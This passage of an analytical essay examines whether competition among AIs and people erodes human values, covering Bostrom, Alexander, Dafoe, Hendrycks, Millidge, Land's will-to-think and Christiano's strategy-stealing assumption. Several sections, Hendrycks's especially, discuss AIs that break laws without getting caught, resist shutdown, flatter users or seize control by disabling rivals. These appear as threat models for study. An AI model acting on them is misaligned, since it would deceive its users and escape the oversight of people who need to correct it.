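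But growth on this scale cannot last. If the gardeners devote 5% of their resources to gardens, the odds reverse only after the growers' resources have grown by a factor of nearly 10⁸⁰, whatever the growth rate. That is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. If growth stopped after a trillionfold increase, the odds would have shifted by a factor of only four, and the gardeners would still own about 96%. If they had devoted half their resources to gardens, the same increase would leave them with about 0.01%. So the outcome depends heavily on the share of resources that the value requires. After growth ends, the shares would keep changing only if the growers could go on taking or buying what the gardeners have.

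The model makes several other assumptions:

- Gardens bring no growth at all. If they brought some, perhaps by attracting better staff, the gardeners would lose ground more slowly. If the gardens brought in more than they cost, the gardeners would win.
- The gardeners spend the same fraction every year, when they might postpone gardening until growth is over.
- Successors keep the ways of their predecessors. Suppose instead that growers holding 0.5% of the growers' resources took up gardening each year, and no gardener gave it up. With r at 0.3, the gardeners' share would never fall below a third.
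- The growers' advantage stays the same however common they become.
- The two groups leave each other alone, without theft, taxes or alliances.
- Some growers exist at the start.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two worlds that this kind of selection might produce, without predicting either. He wants to make readers less confident that evolution, having produced minds and civilisation, will keep producing good things. That record may owe a lot to luck, since observers can arise only on planets where life didn't die out early.

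The first scenario begins with people who live as software. One of them stops doing arithmetic because she can buy it from a specialised program. Then she hires a program to put her thoughts into words, and another to read her goals and run her personal life. Others insist on doing their own thinking, and they lose out because they are less efficient. Programs built to a common standard work together better, so the most productive combinations may look nothing like a human mind. The result could be an immensely rich and complicated society with no conscious being in it. Bostrom fears that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth, though he would not mind if conscious machines replaced biological people.

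Outsourcing might stop well short of this. Programs for mathematics, language and decision-making might work well together only if they were made to fit one another. Minds of roughly human size and shape would then remain efficient. Bostrom thinks this is possible but sees no good reason to count on it, since the human mind may be the best design only for a brain made of neurons.

In the second scenario the workers remain conscious, but they spend their lives on dull, repetitive labour aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Friendship, games, music and other things people enjoy for their own sake become rare or disappear. A taste for such things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it might not help anyone in a different economy.

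People still sing and play, and have been getting richer for two centuries, despite competition. Bostrom's explanation is that human desires have not caught up with modern conditions. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Average income has risen because economies have grown faster than populations, which grow slowly because children take years to grow up. Software people could copy themselves almost instantly, so without limits on copying, their numbers would outgrow even a very fast-growing economy. They would then earn barely enough to keep running, as in Shulman's account, and have little left for gardens or other things they value.

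Another hope is that activities that look useless will survive because they advertise a person's qualities. Peahens like a peacock's tail because only a healthy bird can carry such a burden, and people may joke and write poetry partly for similar reasons. Bostrom doubts that this would protect much of what people value. People who exist as software may have no mates to attract. They could also prove their qualities by letting an auditor inspect them directly, much as a lender today relies on an applicant's bank statements far more than on a Rolex. And some displays are not worth keeping, such as gang violence or ceremonies in which chiefs destroy their own wealth to outdo a rival.

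People can lose this competition by dying out, or by surviving and prospering while their share of the world's resources shrinks, as happens to the gardeners in the model. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives go to something else. Whether it is a disaster depends on what the gardeners wanted. They have lost nothing if they only wanted gardens for their own grandchildren, but nearly everything if they hoped for gardens on every planet.

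Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that individuals could protect what they value by spending their own money on it. More productive rivals might rob them, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Their descendants might stop caring about the same things. And the survival of people who live well is a public good, so everyone may want it but leave others to pay for it.

Descendants can also change in the other direction. According to one study that Bostrom cites, women with a university education had 35% lower reproductive success than women with less than seven years of schooling. Education has spread anyway, because schools also teach the children of people who never went to university. A value can survive even if the people who hold it reproduce more slowly, as long as enough others adopt it. To guard against unwanted conversions, Bostrom suggests that people who alter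 their own minds first give someone they trust the power to reverse the change.

Bostrom also allows that the less efficient side might survive an open conflict. Unlike plants or animals, people can form alliances, and some of the gardeners could end up on the winning side. If minds could prove that their commitments were permanent, those gardeners would be safe for good. He thinks this would be a wasteful and dangerous way to reach safety, and prefers a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

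A country that expects rivals to overtake it may give up what it values before that happens, so it could lose its gardens centuries earlier than the model predicts.

### Giving up a value for nothing

In Bostrom's scenarios, efficient newcomers displace everyone else, whereas *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) concentrates on people who sacrifice something they value and end up no further ahead. The writer Scott Alexander wrote the essay after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the philosopher Nick Land. One of his examples, which *Quote explainer* reproduces, starts with a few rats who lounge about on an island full of food and compose great works of art. In a few generations there are ten thousand rats, as many as the island can feed, and in each new generation some must die. One sect then abandons art to spend more time looking for food, and the others have to do the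 same or die out.

In the end the island still feeds ten thousand rats, but they have no art. In Alexander's general description of such traps, quoted on LessWrong, people who sacrifice a value for a competitive advantage prosper and people who refuse die out, until "everyone's relative status is about the same as before" but everyone is worse off. Similarly, the first of the two insurance companies to stop explaining its refusals gains customers, but once both have stopped, neither has an advantage. The comparison is not exact, because the insurers' customers get cheaper and faster service, while the rats get nothing in return for their art.

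According to Alexander, spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold these traps back, and technology will weaken all three. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues, more hopefully, that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish rather than entirely selfish. But the gardeners are 95% devoted to growth and still lose. A little unselfishness can win only if it brings some advantage. It might if people were willing to punish cheats even at some harm to themselves, because everyone would then gain less from cheating.

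In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe connects the argument to choices that governments and companies already face. He starts with AI developers who neglect safety to win a race, then points out that the same pressure applies to anything people value that reduces competitive performance. He calls the result value erosion. He gives privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible examples from today's global economy.

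Dafoe (2022) gives an example of this reasoning. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress included the argument that the proposal to break up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. This shows how readily a company can use foreign competition as an argument, but Facebook had its own reasons for doing so, and the example doesn't establish that the argument was correct.

People in rich countries have become freer and healthier through two centuries of economic and military competition, which seems to count against value erosion. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. He suggests that it improved after the industrial revolution because machines made human workers more productive, and national power came to depend on educated, free and supportive citizens. AI could end that dependence, as Kulveit and colleagues also warn. If Dafoe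 is right, the last two centuries show that competition can be good for people while national power depends on them, but are weak evidence about what happens when it no longer does.

He is unsure whether slowness helps. Gradual erosion gives people more time to notice and agree on a response than a sudden catastrophe would, but it may never seem urgent enough to act on. Someone who resists alone may not last. As Dafoe told 80,000 Hours in an interview, a group with an advantage eventually forces the others to adopt its ways or takes over their resources.

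### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI systems themselves. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems already meet these conditions. Companies use many different systems, developers build new models with the code, data and designs of old ones, and customers abandon some products while competitors imitate others. Some selection is certainly happening, then, and the dispute is about which traits it favours.

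Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it leaves its eggs in another bird's nest. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so it will tend to earn more and other companies will copy it. Systems that are difficult to switch off will also tend to last longer.

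Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the contrast between Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and later systems. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Modern systems learn for themselves and perform far better, but even their developers understand them poorly. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish, since a system can be hard to understand and still do what its owner wants.

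People also do most of the selecting, and they have reasons to choose obedient systems. Our ancestors bred wolves into dogs, and AI companies might do something similar. Hendrycks answers that people reward what looks good to them. If an AI knows more than its users, flattery or a convincing mistake may earn more approval than an unwelcome truth. The software reviewers who approved more and more changes without comment had this problem, because they could not select for good code they had not read. Breeding also takes generations, and AI generations could become very short if AI systems designed their own successors, leaving people little time to notice an unwanted trait before it spread.

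### Competition as the source of values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks these arguments leave out where values came from. In a talk in December 2025, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he considers a world with perhaps trillions of competing AIs, none of which dominates. (He agrees that if a single AI came to dominate, everything would depend on whether people had aligned it.) The usual fear is that competition would strip all these AIs of their values and turn them into identical machines for acquiring resources.

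Competition in nature does not seem to produce a single winner. Plankton compete about as hard as any living thing, in water that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced all the rest. An organism that puts more energy into one ability has less for others, and further gains in an ability usually bring diminishing returns. Each new species also creates opportunities for others to live on it or around it.

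Diversity also survives because of frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy loses its advantage as it spreads. Other species gain more from learning to counter it, and species with unrelated strategies do better. Suppose the growers' advantage in the model shrank as their share of wealth rose, and vanished at 60% because every rival had by then learned to exploit their habits. The growers' share would stop there, and the gardeners would keep the rest.

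Human values came out of fierce competition too. Millidge argues that a group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured the feelings that hold groups together. Affection encourages people to help one another, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Play and curiosity lead them to try things that may prove useful. Societies then turned these drives into ideas such as duty, honour and justice, and taught them to each new generation. Millidge regards liberalism as a later invention of the same kind, since it lets people who disagree work together, and liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

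If so, the model's first assumption is often false, because much of what people value helps them compete. Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about spare resources. He thinks that when competition relaxes, values mostly drift at random and usually get worse, which is close to Hanson's complaint about peace and wealth. He expects competing AIs to discover the benefits of cooperation too, and perhaps to develop something like friendship and justice. They would have a head start, because language models have already learned human ideas about kindness and duty from what people have written.

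### Whether AI societies would meet his conditions

Millidge does not think cooperation evolves everywhere. He names six conditions that helped it evolve among humans: roughly equal power, interactions that can benefit both sides, ways to prevent cheating and deception, memory and reputation, good communication, and limited computing power.

A standard example from game theory shows why memory matters. Two traders each decide whether to deal honestly. If both do, each earns 3. If one cheats an honest partner, the cheater earns 5 and the partner earns nothing. If both cheat, each earns 1. In a single meeting, each trader earns more by cheating, whatever the other does. Now suppose they may meet again, and a trader who has been cheated never deals honestly with that partner again. Someone who cheats an honest partner earns 5 once and 1 in each later meeting, while two traders who stay honest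 each earn 3 every time. On average, honesty then earns at least as much as cheating if the chance of another meeting is always one half or more.

AIs could meet this condition better than people do. They might run for a long time, remember every past dealing and share what they know about cheats. They could also pass their internal states to one another instead of putting everything into words. But an AI's reputation is useful only if others can tell who it is. If it can cheat and then reappear under a new name, or merge with another AI, its past conduct is much harder to hold against it. Millidge himself notes that merging would undermine the usual theory, which assumes separate agents.

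Equal power is the condition that matters most for people. A trader strong enough to take 4 by force in every meeting has no reason to settle for the 3 it would earn by honest trade, however often the two traders expect to meet. Millidge sees a big difference between an AI that is more powerful than anyone else and one that is more powerful than everyone else combined, because a coalition can restrain the first. That could work if many AIs of similar strength existed. But humans would add little to such a coalition if the power gap between them and the AIs became as large as the gaps he expects in speed and communication.

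Whether two parties can both gain from trading depends on what they want. People want many things at different times, which gives them plenty to trade. Millidge points out that an AI interested only in paperclips and another interested only in staplers would have less to offer each other.

AIs might prevent cheating so well that some human values would lose their purpose. If AIs could read one another's thoughts, deception might become impossible, and they would no longer need anger at liars. Millidge thinks this might be an improvement. Reading thoughts could even favour sincere honesty, because an AI would do well to choose partners that value keeping promises for its own sake and do so even when they could gain by breaking them. But people who couldn't read an AI's thoughts couldn't reward it for such sincerity, so it might be sincere with other AIs but not with those people.

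Limited computing power gives people a reason to follow moral rules, because rules save effort. Someone who follows the rule "don't steal" doesn't have to work out whether she could get away with taking each unguarded purse she sees. A very capable AI could do that calculation every time. It might conclude that stealing is never in its interest and behave perfectly, but it would not value honesty as a person does.

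A commenter in the discussion under the talk replies that this hardly takes a superintelligence. As a child he asked his parents to drive him places, and he dropped the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. He thinks cooperation based on such habits is fragile, because allies will betray one another once they notice that they would benefit from it. He wants a future in which people care about their friends for their friends' own sake, and he doubts that competition would produce such friendship among AIs able to work out when friendly behaviour is useful. Similarly, in the gardening example, competition may preserve people who grow vegetables for sale without preserving anyone who loves a garden.

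### Whether cooperation would include people

Even if AIs did develop trust and friendship among themselves, they might not extend them to people. Another commenter compares AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements. These are useful qualities, but he doesn't care about corporations for their own sake, and would consider a world containing only corporations dead. A third points out that humans became cooperative with others of similar power, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

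People might still earn a place by being useful. Groups often make better decisions when their members think differently, and Hendrycks allows that AIs might at first include humans for this reason. But he notes that although a jury may judge better than a single expert, it won't if half the jurors are toddlers. He doesn't expect AIs to keep including humans once AIs are better at nearly everything.

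Millidge also speculates that AIs might merge into enormous shared minds, which would need values attractive enough for others to join. A commenter doubts that the values would need to be attractive. If a mind that wants paperclips has 99% of the bargaining power and one that wants staples has 1%, both could gain by merging into a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Each party would benefit in proportion to its bargaining power, so a party with none would get nothing.

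Competition once produced human values, but that is also a poor guarantee that new competition will preserve them. According to Hendrycks, evolution gave people a strong appetite for sugar and fat, which now makes them ill because food is plentiful. One commenter thinks evolution could have produced other tool-using social animals whose instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Both legs work for walking, and neither has to turn into the other. AIs could likewise cooperate without affection or play. The plankton example offers little reassurance either, because competition has preserved a great variety of species while driving countless particular ones extinct.

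In a reply in the discussion, a commenter who appears to be Millidge concedes most of this, saying that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but not reliably. Cooperation may be a common result, but it need not involve humans or lead to values that people would consider good.

An important part of his case still holds. Competition does not have to eliminate every value except the pursuit of growth, as it would for agents with the locust-like values Carlsmith describes. Keeping promises to trading partners can earn people more than it costs them, and under the model those people should then gain ground. The values most at risk are those whose beneficiaries can give nothing back, such as caring for people who will never recover, and those that nobody else rewards, such as understanding a treaty for its own sake.

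Millidge admits he has no good answer to what people should do. He suggests making as many AIs as possible share at least some human values, so that they would have reasons to band together against any that did not. He also suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part, but today's brain implants are far from making that possible. His coalition would therefore protect people only if enough of its members already cared about them, which would depend on how well developers had aligned those AIs before the competition began.

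## Do minds that value intelligence above all think better?

Competition may preserve promise-keeping because trading partners reward it. But it might also favour the growth of intelligence over all other values. In that case, people who wanted to match an AI's thinking would eventually have to make this their highest goal too, and care about their children or gardens only as far as these made them cleverer. The philosopher Nick Land thinks intelligence is developing this way and welcomes it.

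### Land's will-to-think

Land set out his view in posts on his blog. He calls the desire to think better, wherever that may lead, the will-to-think. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any agent, whatever it wants, needs to survive, acquire resources, use them efficiently and find new ways of doing things.
2. Nature contains no purposes beyond these. Whatever people now value for its own sake began as a means and grew into an end.
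3. The most important of these drives is the drive to become more intelligent, because intelligence helps with all the others.
4. An intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will therefore outcompete one directed at any other goal.
5. Becoming more intelligent changes an agent's values in ways it cannot foresee, so an agent that insists on keeping its present values has to limit its own thinking.
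6. An agent that accepts this limit trusts something above intelligence as a guide to what it should do. It cannot defend that choice by reasoning, because it would then be relying on intelligence after all.

Land concludes that whatever people want, they should first want more intelligent minds. He states the second step of his argument most bluntly in his post *Against Orthogonality*, quoted in the blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys*: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value."

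The last two steps rely on a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original version, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill, and he refuses because he doesn't want people to die. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land thinks refusing this pill is self-defeating.

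But Gandhi has other options. He could look for a weaker pill, or first work out which of his values he most wants to protect. He can also rely on thinking without valuing it above everything else. Land's conclusion has a similar flaw. Minds may need intelligence for almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that intelligence is what they really want, just as people don't necessarily want money for its own sake because they need it to buy things.

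The claim that all values began as means may well be true. Evolution presumably gave parents love for their children because loved children were more likely to survive, but parents who learn this still love them. If means have often turned into ends, nature has produced many final values, and the growth of intelligence is at most one of them. *Of Machines and Monkeys* also treats the claim as plausible but draws the opposite conclusion to Land's. It argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, people are free to choose their own goals, and they might choose to promote healthy and happy societies or simply to love their neighbours.

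The fourth step could be true even if the rest of the argument failed. It is a prediction about which minds will win, and it depends on how goals and intelligence are related.

### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Land argues against the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as the claim that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a superintelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island.

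Such a mind might be irrational in some richer sense. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. That preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligence with a bizarre goal is possible. Stronger forms hold that developers could build one as easily as a superintelligence with any other goal, or that an AI would keep such a goal while it improved itself and competed with others. Bostrom's definition commits him only to the weak form, although he also thinks it would be easier to build an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with human values.

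The philosopher Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the weak form of the thesis with two exceptions. It doesn't cover goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes an agent twenty years to look up, or goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. For any other goal, he argues, someone who denies the thesis has to make the extraordinary claim that people would fail to design an efficient machine with that goal, even if they had a million years and vast resources and a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless they succeeded.

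Human examples give Armstrong's view some support. His examples of brilliant scientists and mathematicians include the humane Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Ted Kaczynski, who murdered people with homemade bombs. But human minds are all built alike, so they show only a small part of the range of possible minds.

The weak form seems right. But Land's goal refers to the agent's intelligence, so it falls under Armstrong's second exception. Armstrong could therefore still be right even if highly intelligent minds had this goal unusually often.

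### Intelligence as a means

Bostrom's paper also explains why Land's drives would appear in so many different minds. Very different final goals tend to favour the same means, which is called instrumental convergence. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi can calculate more if it survives, acquires more computers, develops better technology and thinks better. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a later version that wanted something else would stop calculating. An AI that wants to cure diseases has reason to do all the same things.

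The standard reply to Land is that a mind doesn't have to value intelligence for its own sake to keep improving it. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi would study physics and redesign its own software as thoroughly as Land's ideal mind, as long as this helped it calculate more digits.

A mind that values intelligence above all and one that values it only as a means would behave differently once more thinking stopped helping. Bostrom points out that information has no value as a means if it will never change a decision, and that an agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

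The mind Land describes would keep all of its intelligence, which could be a disadvantage in a competition. A mind that values intelligence for its own sake will use resources to gain knowledge it never applies. A rival that cared only about winning would acquire as much intelligence as winning required and put the rest of its resources into something else, such as defences. If competition favours any single goal, it should favour the rival's goal of winning.

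### Two researchers

People who love a subject often seem to think better about it. Suppose Ana and Beth are equally talented researchers. Ana loves inquiry for its own sake, while Beth cares about biology only because she wants to cure the disease that killed her brother. Both notice a strange result in a bacterium. Investigating it would take a month and, if the result turned out to matter, would bring the cure ten years closer.

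Ana investigates because the result is strange. Beth first asks whether it is worth her time. Investigating would take one month and save 120 months if the result matters. If the chance of that is 1 in 50, the expected saving is 2.4 months, so she investigates too. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected saving is only 0.6 months, so she returns to her main project.

If Beth estimates these chances well, she should find the cure sooner on average, because Ana spends many months on strange results that don't help cure anything. Ana will probably learn more about bacteria. But if Beth consistently thinks the chance is 1 in 200 when it is really 1 in 50, she will ignore results that would have helped her, and Ana may find the cure first without looking for it. Beth could easily make this mistake, since it is hard to know in advance where an odd result will lead.

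Beth also has problems that better estimates would not solve. She might decide that a month of open-ended exploration would be useful and then find that she can't get interested. She might give up after ten years without a result, or want a drug to work so badly that she misreads the trial. Ana enjoys the work whatever the answer is. But once she understands the disease, she may lose interest and leave the dull work of testing treatments to someone else.

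So a love of inquiry can make someone a better researcher even by Beth's standards, because it makes up for ordinary human weaknesses, such as people misjudging odd results and being unable to choose what interests them. A machine that could plan its own motivation might not have these weaknesses. If it found that it usually underestimated the chances fourfold, it could multiply its estimates by four. It could also reserve a tenth of its time for questions with no known use, and never get bored with them, while keeping the cure as its only final goal.

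Such a machine would have a reason not to make itself love inquiry above all, because it might then stop caring about the cure. Bostrom describes cases in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals, for example so that partners who can inspect those goals will cooperate with it. Beth's machine might likewise make itself love truth if other laboratories would share data only with machines that did. But it would do this to win their trust, and its reasoning would not necessarily improve.

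All this assumes a machine that can examine and reliably change its own motivation. Modern AI systems get whatever goals they have through training, and a trained system might be more like Beth than like the ideal planner.

### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) defends a narrower version of Land's claim about competition. The essay accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it, and that a genius obsessed with paperclips is possible. But it argues that such an obsession would be unlikely to last, because when agents improve themselves and compete in complicated environments, those whose goals lead naturally to greater intelligence, more options and a better understanding of the world would have a systematic advantage.

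One reason is that keeping a narrow goal would hold an AI back. A paperclip is a bent piece of wire to a person, but an AI whose understanding of physics kept changing would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip in its new terms. It would also have to go on wanting paperclips after learning that it wanted them only because of an accident in its training. And it would have to reject changes that would make it more adaptable but less attached to paperclips. A rival that wanted only to become more capable would avoid these burdens.

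These disadvantages may be small. Suppose keeping track of what counts as a paperclip always takes a thousandth of an AI's resources. In the model of gardeners and growers, even if the rival grew by a factor of 10⁸⁰, the odds would shift in its favour by only about 20%. If the task stayed the same size while the AI grew, the shift would be even smaller. The disadvantage would be serious only if the goal became much harder to interpret as the AI learned more.

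The essay's other reason is that learning changes goals. It draws on Jessica Taylor's *obliqueness thesis*, which holds that minds do not divide neatly into beliefs that change with learning and values that stay fixed. For example, a medieval doctor might have wanted to balance the four humours in his patients' bodies. If he had learned that the humours did not exist, he could not have kept this goal as it was, and he might have decided that he really wanted his patients to be healthy.

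The essay goes further than Taylor by arguing that these changes have a direction. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the radiation left over from the early universe, and the author expects an AI's goals to expand in a similar way, towards ever greater intelligence. But the doctor turned to health, not to knowledge for its own sake, and the essay's other examples of human concerns include animal welfare, monasteries and fictional characters. These examples show that goals can grow far beyond their origins, but not that they grow towards intelligence.

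### Objections to the selection argument

Defenders of orthogonality can reply that their thesis is about which minds can be built, not which ones competition favours. Armstrong says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence vary freely over time. A mind obsessed with paperclips could be possible even if it usually lost to its rivals.

The essay accepts this weak form and challenges only the stronger prediction that arbitrary goals would survive training, self-improvement and competition. The weak form is already a warning to AI developers, because it means that making a system more intelligent will not by itself give it good goals. The stronger prediction matters more to people asking whether their own goals could survive a long race to keep up with AI.

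A commenter on the essay doubts that competition favours great intelligence, since ants have been very successful without it. The commenter suggests that small programs that copied themselves using few resources and took useful parts from one another might overwhelm a few brilliant rivals by being fast, numerous and varied. The author replies that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That seems right about ants, which evolve slowly, but the commenter's programs would adapt much faster.

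The same commenter had trouble making the essay's claim concrete enough to bet on. The essay does list findings that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models keeping exactly the goals they were trained to have while their understanding of the world changed, or agents with narrow targets regularly beating intelligence-seekers in complex environments. But it offers no experiments on either question, so its prediction remains untested.

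The essay treats the possibility of an early winner as the crux. An AI with a pointless goal might need to win only once, because if it got far enough ahead to disable all its rivals, nothing would be left to select against it. The essay answers that staying in control forever would require great intelligence, since the winner would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants. But an AI that wanted paperclips could do all this in order to make more of them.

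### Goals that can wait

Competition rewards agents for what they do, whatever their reasons. An AI that values intelligence above all and an AI that wants paperclips but waits until after the race to make them could act almost identically during it. A modest version of Land's claim therefore still holds: competition favours agents that invest heavily in intelligence and penalises goals that divert resources from that investment before the race ends.

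Postponing goals may be riskier for people than for machines. Someone who spends thirty years making money so that she can paint in retirement may find that she no longer wants to paint. An AI that could reliably protect its final goals would not have this problem. If people treat intelligence as their highest goal for a few decades, it could really become their highest goal, just as the scholar who learned to skim came to value speed.

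Many human goals cannot wait. A six-year-old needs her parents this year, and a sick friend may not live until the competition ends. People can keep such goals without valuing intelligence above their children, but they have to acquire intelligence as a means, by improving their own thinking or using AI, and accept falling somewhat behind. In the gardening model, a family spends 5% of its resources on what cannot wait, while a rival spends nothing on it. By the time the rival has grown a thousandfold, the family has about 70% of what it would otherwise have had. This assumes that the family's AI is as capable as the rival's and pursues the family's goals.

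## Can people use an AI's strategies for their own ends?

The family that spends 5% of its resources on what cannot wait could use the other 95% exactly as its rival does and decide later what to do with the proceeds. If this works, people can compete without giving up their values, because they can gain power first and use it for their own purposes afterwards. Researchers call copying a rival's strategy in this way "strategy-stealing".

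### From board games to coalitions

The name comes from a proof about games. In the 1940s the mathematician John Nash used it to show that the first player can always win at Hex, a board game that cannot end in a draw. Noughts and crosses is a simpler example. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if she were the second player. If the strategy ever required a square she already had, she could take any free square instead. An extra cross never hurts, so she would win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

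The strategy-stealing proof works only if both players have the same moves and an extra move does no harm. It fails for chess, where a player sometimes loses only because she has to move. It also doesn't provide a winning strategy. Nash showed that one exists for Hex without finding it, but people competing with an AI would need an actual plan.

Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, applied a similar idea to groups that compete for a fixed total. Each player chooses an action and receives a share of the total, under rules that treat all players alike. Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition that knows how the last player chooses. If all 99 choose in that same way, nothing distinguishes any player from the others, so each expects a hundredth of the total and the coalition expects 99%. Unknown facts about the world may affect who gets what, but they don't favour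 the last player.

More generally, for any whole number k above one, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. It can do this by dividing into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and having each group copy that side.

Coalitions that don't divide evenly can do worse than their size suggests. Suppose five people each pick red or blue. Everyone who picks the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who pick the other colour share the money. Two partners agree to pick different colours. The other three do best by splitting two and one, but they still lose 50 cents overall to the pair, even though they outnumber it.

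A minority has no guarantee. In one game, 100 people each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who pick the most popular number share a prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random number, the other 49 can expect less than a thousandth of the prize between them. So Taylor's result is good news for people only if they and their AI systems start with most of the power.

Taylor also points out that a coalition has to know something about its opponents' strategies before it can copy them, and that the best action depends on a player's situation. For example, if an AI grows rich by buying the only deep harbour on a coast, nobody else can buy that harbour. People would instead need to copy the AI's way of turning its situation into resources, and it isn't obvious how to learn that by watching the AI.

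### Christiano's assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) asks whether this argument could apply to the real world. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people formed 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, they should end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

The answer depends on what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI has for shaping the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is power or resources that people can decide how to use later, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

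Making money is the simplest strategy to copy, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits to its owner. Other strategies are harder to copy. A group can gain influence by working mainly with people who share its values, but this helps a large group more than a small one, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not vice versa. A parliament might also have obscure rules that happen to favour one set of values. The other side could not copy that advantage, though a majority might be able to replace the parliament.

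The assumption offers an answer to the growth model, in which gardeners lose wealth share to growers because they spend part of their resources on gardens every year. They could instead reinvest everything, keep their 99%, and plant their gardens once growth had ended. If they didn't want to wait, they could put 5% of their current wealth into a fund, pay for gardens from its returns, and reinvest the other 95%. Their share of everything being reinvested would then fall only once, to about 98.9%, but their gardens would stay the same size while the economy grew.

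Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to work with, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail.

### Eleven ways to fail

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Lukas Finnveden sorts most of the eleven failures into three causes: some goals make influence easier to gain, some contests are not over a fixed total, and people want things besides influence.

Christiano worries most about alignment failure. If every very capable AI turned out to want paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for people who wanted paperclips but wouldn't help anyone else. Large organisations could cause a similar problem. They might work much better when they pursue easily measured targets, which would give an advantage to people who cared about those targets. Christiano worries less about this, because companies mostly use their influence to pay their employees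 and shareholders. He doubts that organisations can defend interests that no influential person shares.

Agents with simple goals may also find it easier to work together. A group of AIs could write down a formula that combined their aims and act as one, while people argued about who should control a joint project. The AIs could use their 1% much more efficiently than people used their 99%. Christiano thinks people have reasonable ways to deal with this. For example, several groups could pool their resources and hold a lottery for control of them, with each group's chance of winning proportional to its contribution. They could postpone the draw until they were wiser and had bargained over what the winner might do.

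Persuasion may favour simple goals too. It might be easier to convert people to an ideology such as making the universe as complex as possible than to a subtler mixture of concerns. People with subtle values could not copy that advantage. Values also change between generations. Christiano imagines a sixteenth-century nobleman who has very specific wishes for the future and no good way to secure them. If the nobleman instead trusted later generations to be wiser, he would only have to make sure that civilisation survived. Christiano is much less worried about ordinary generational change than about other drift, since it produced his own values. He is more worried about changes that genetic engineering might cause.

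Threats can give a minority far more than its share. Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it would lose far more than the minority if the world ended. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is but could imagine it being very serious. Reckless agents have a related advantage, since they can use profitable technologies that might kill everyone. Christiano thinks this matters less, because someone trying to cause extinction is much more likely to do so than someone who risks it by accident.

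People also have bodies to protect. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, while its own weak points might be power stations and chip factories. Either side might be more vulnerable. If an aligned AI's goal is whatever its owner wants, an opponent could also change that goal by manipulating her. She could protect herself by avoiding nearly all contact with other people, but few would accept such a life.

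People also care about more than the distant future. If an AI puts everything into gaining influence and people put in only a tenth of what they have, the AI's share of influence could grow from 1% to roughly 10%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might reverse by taxing savers. The last item on his list concerns civilisations inside computer simulations. He finds its implications hard to judge but sees no obvious reason why it would break the assumption.

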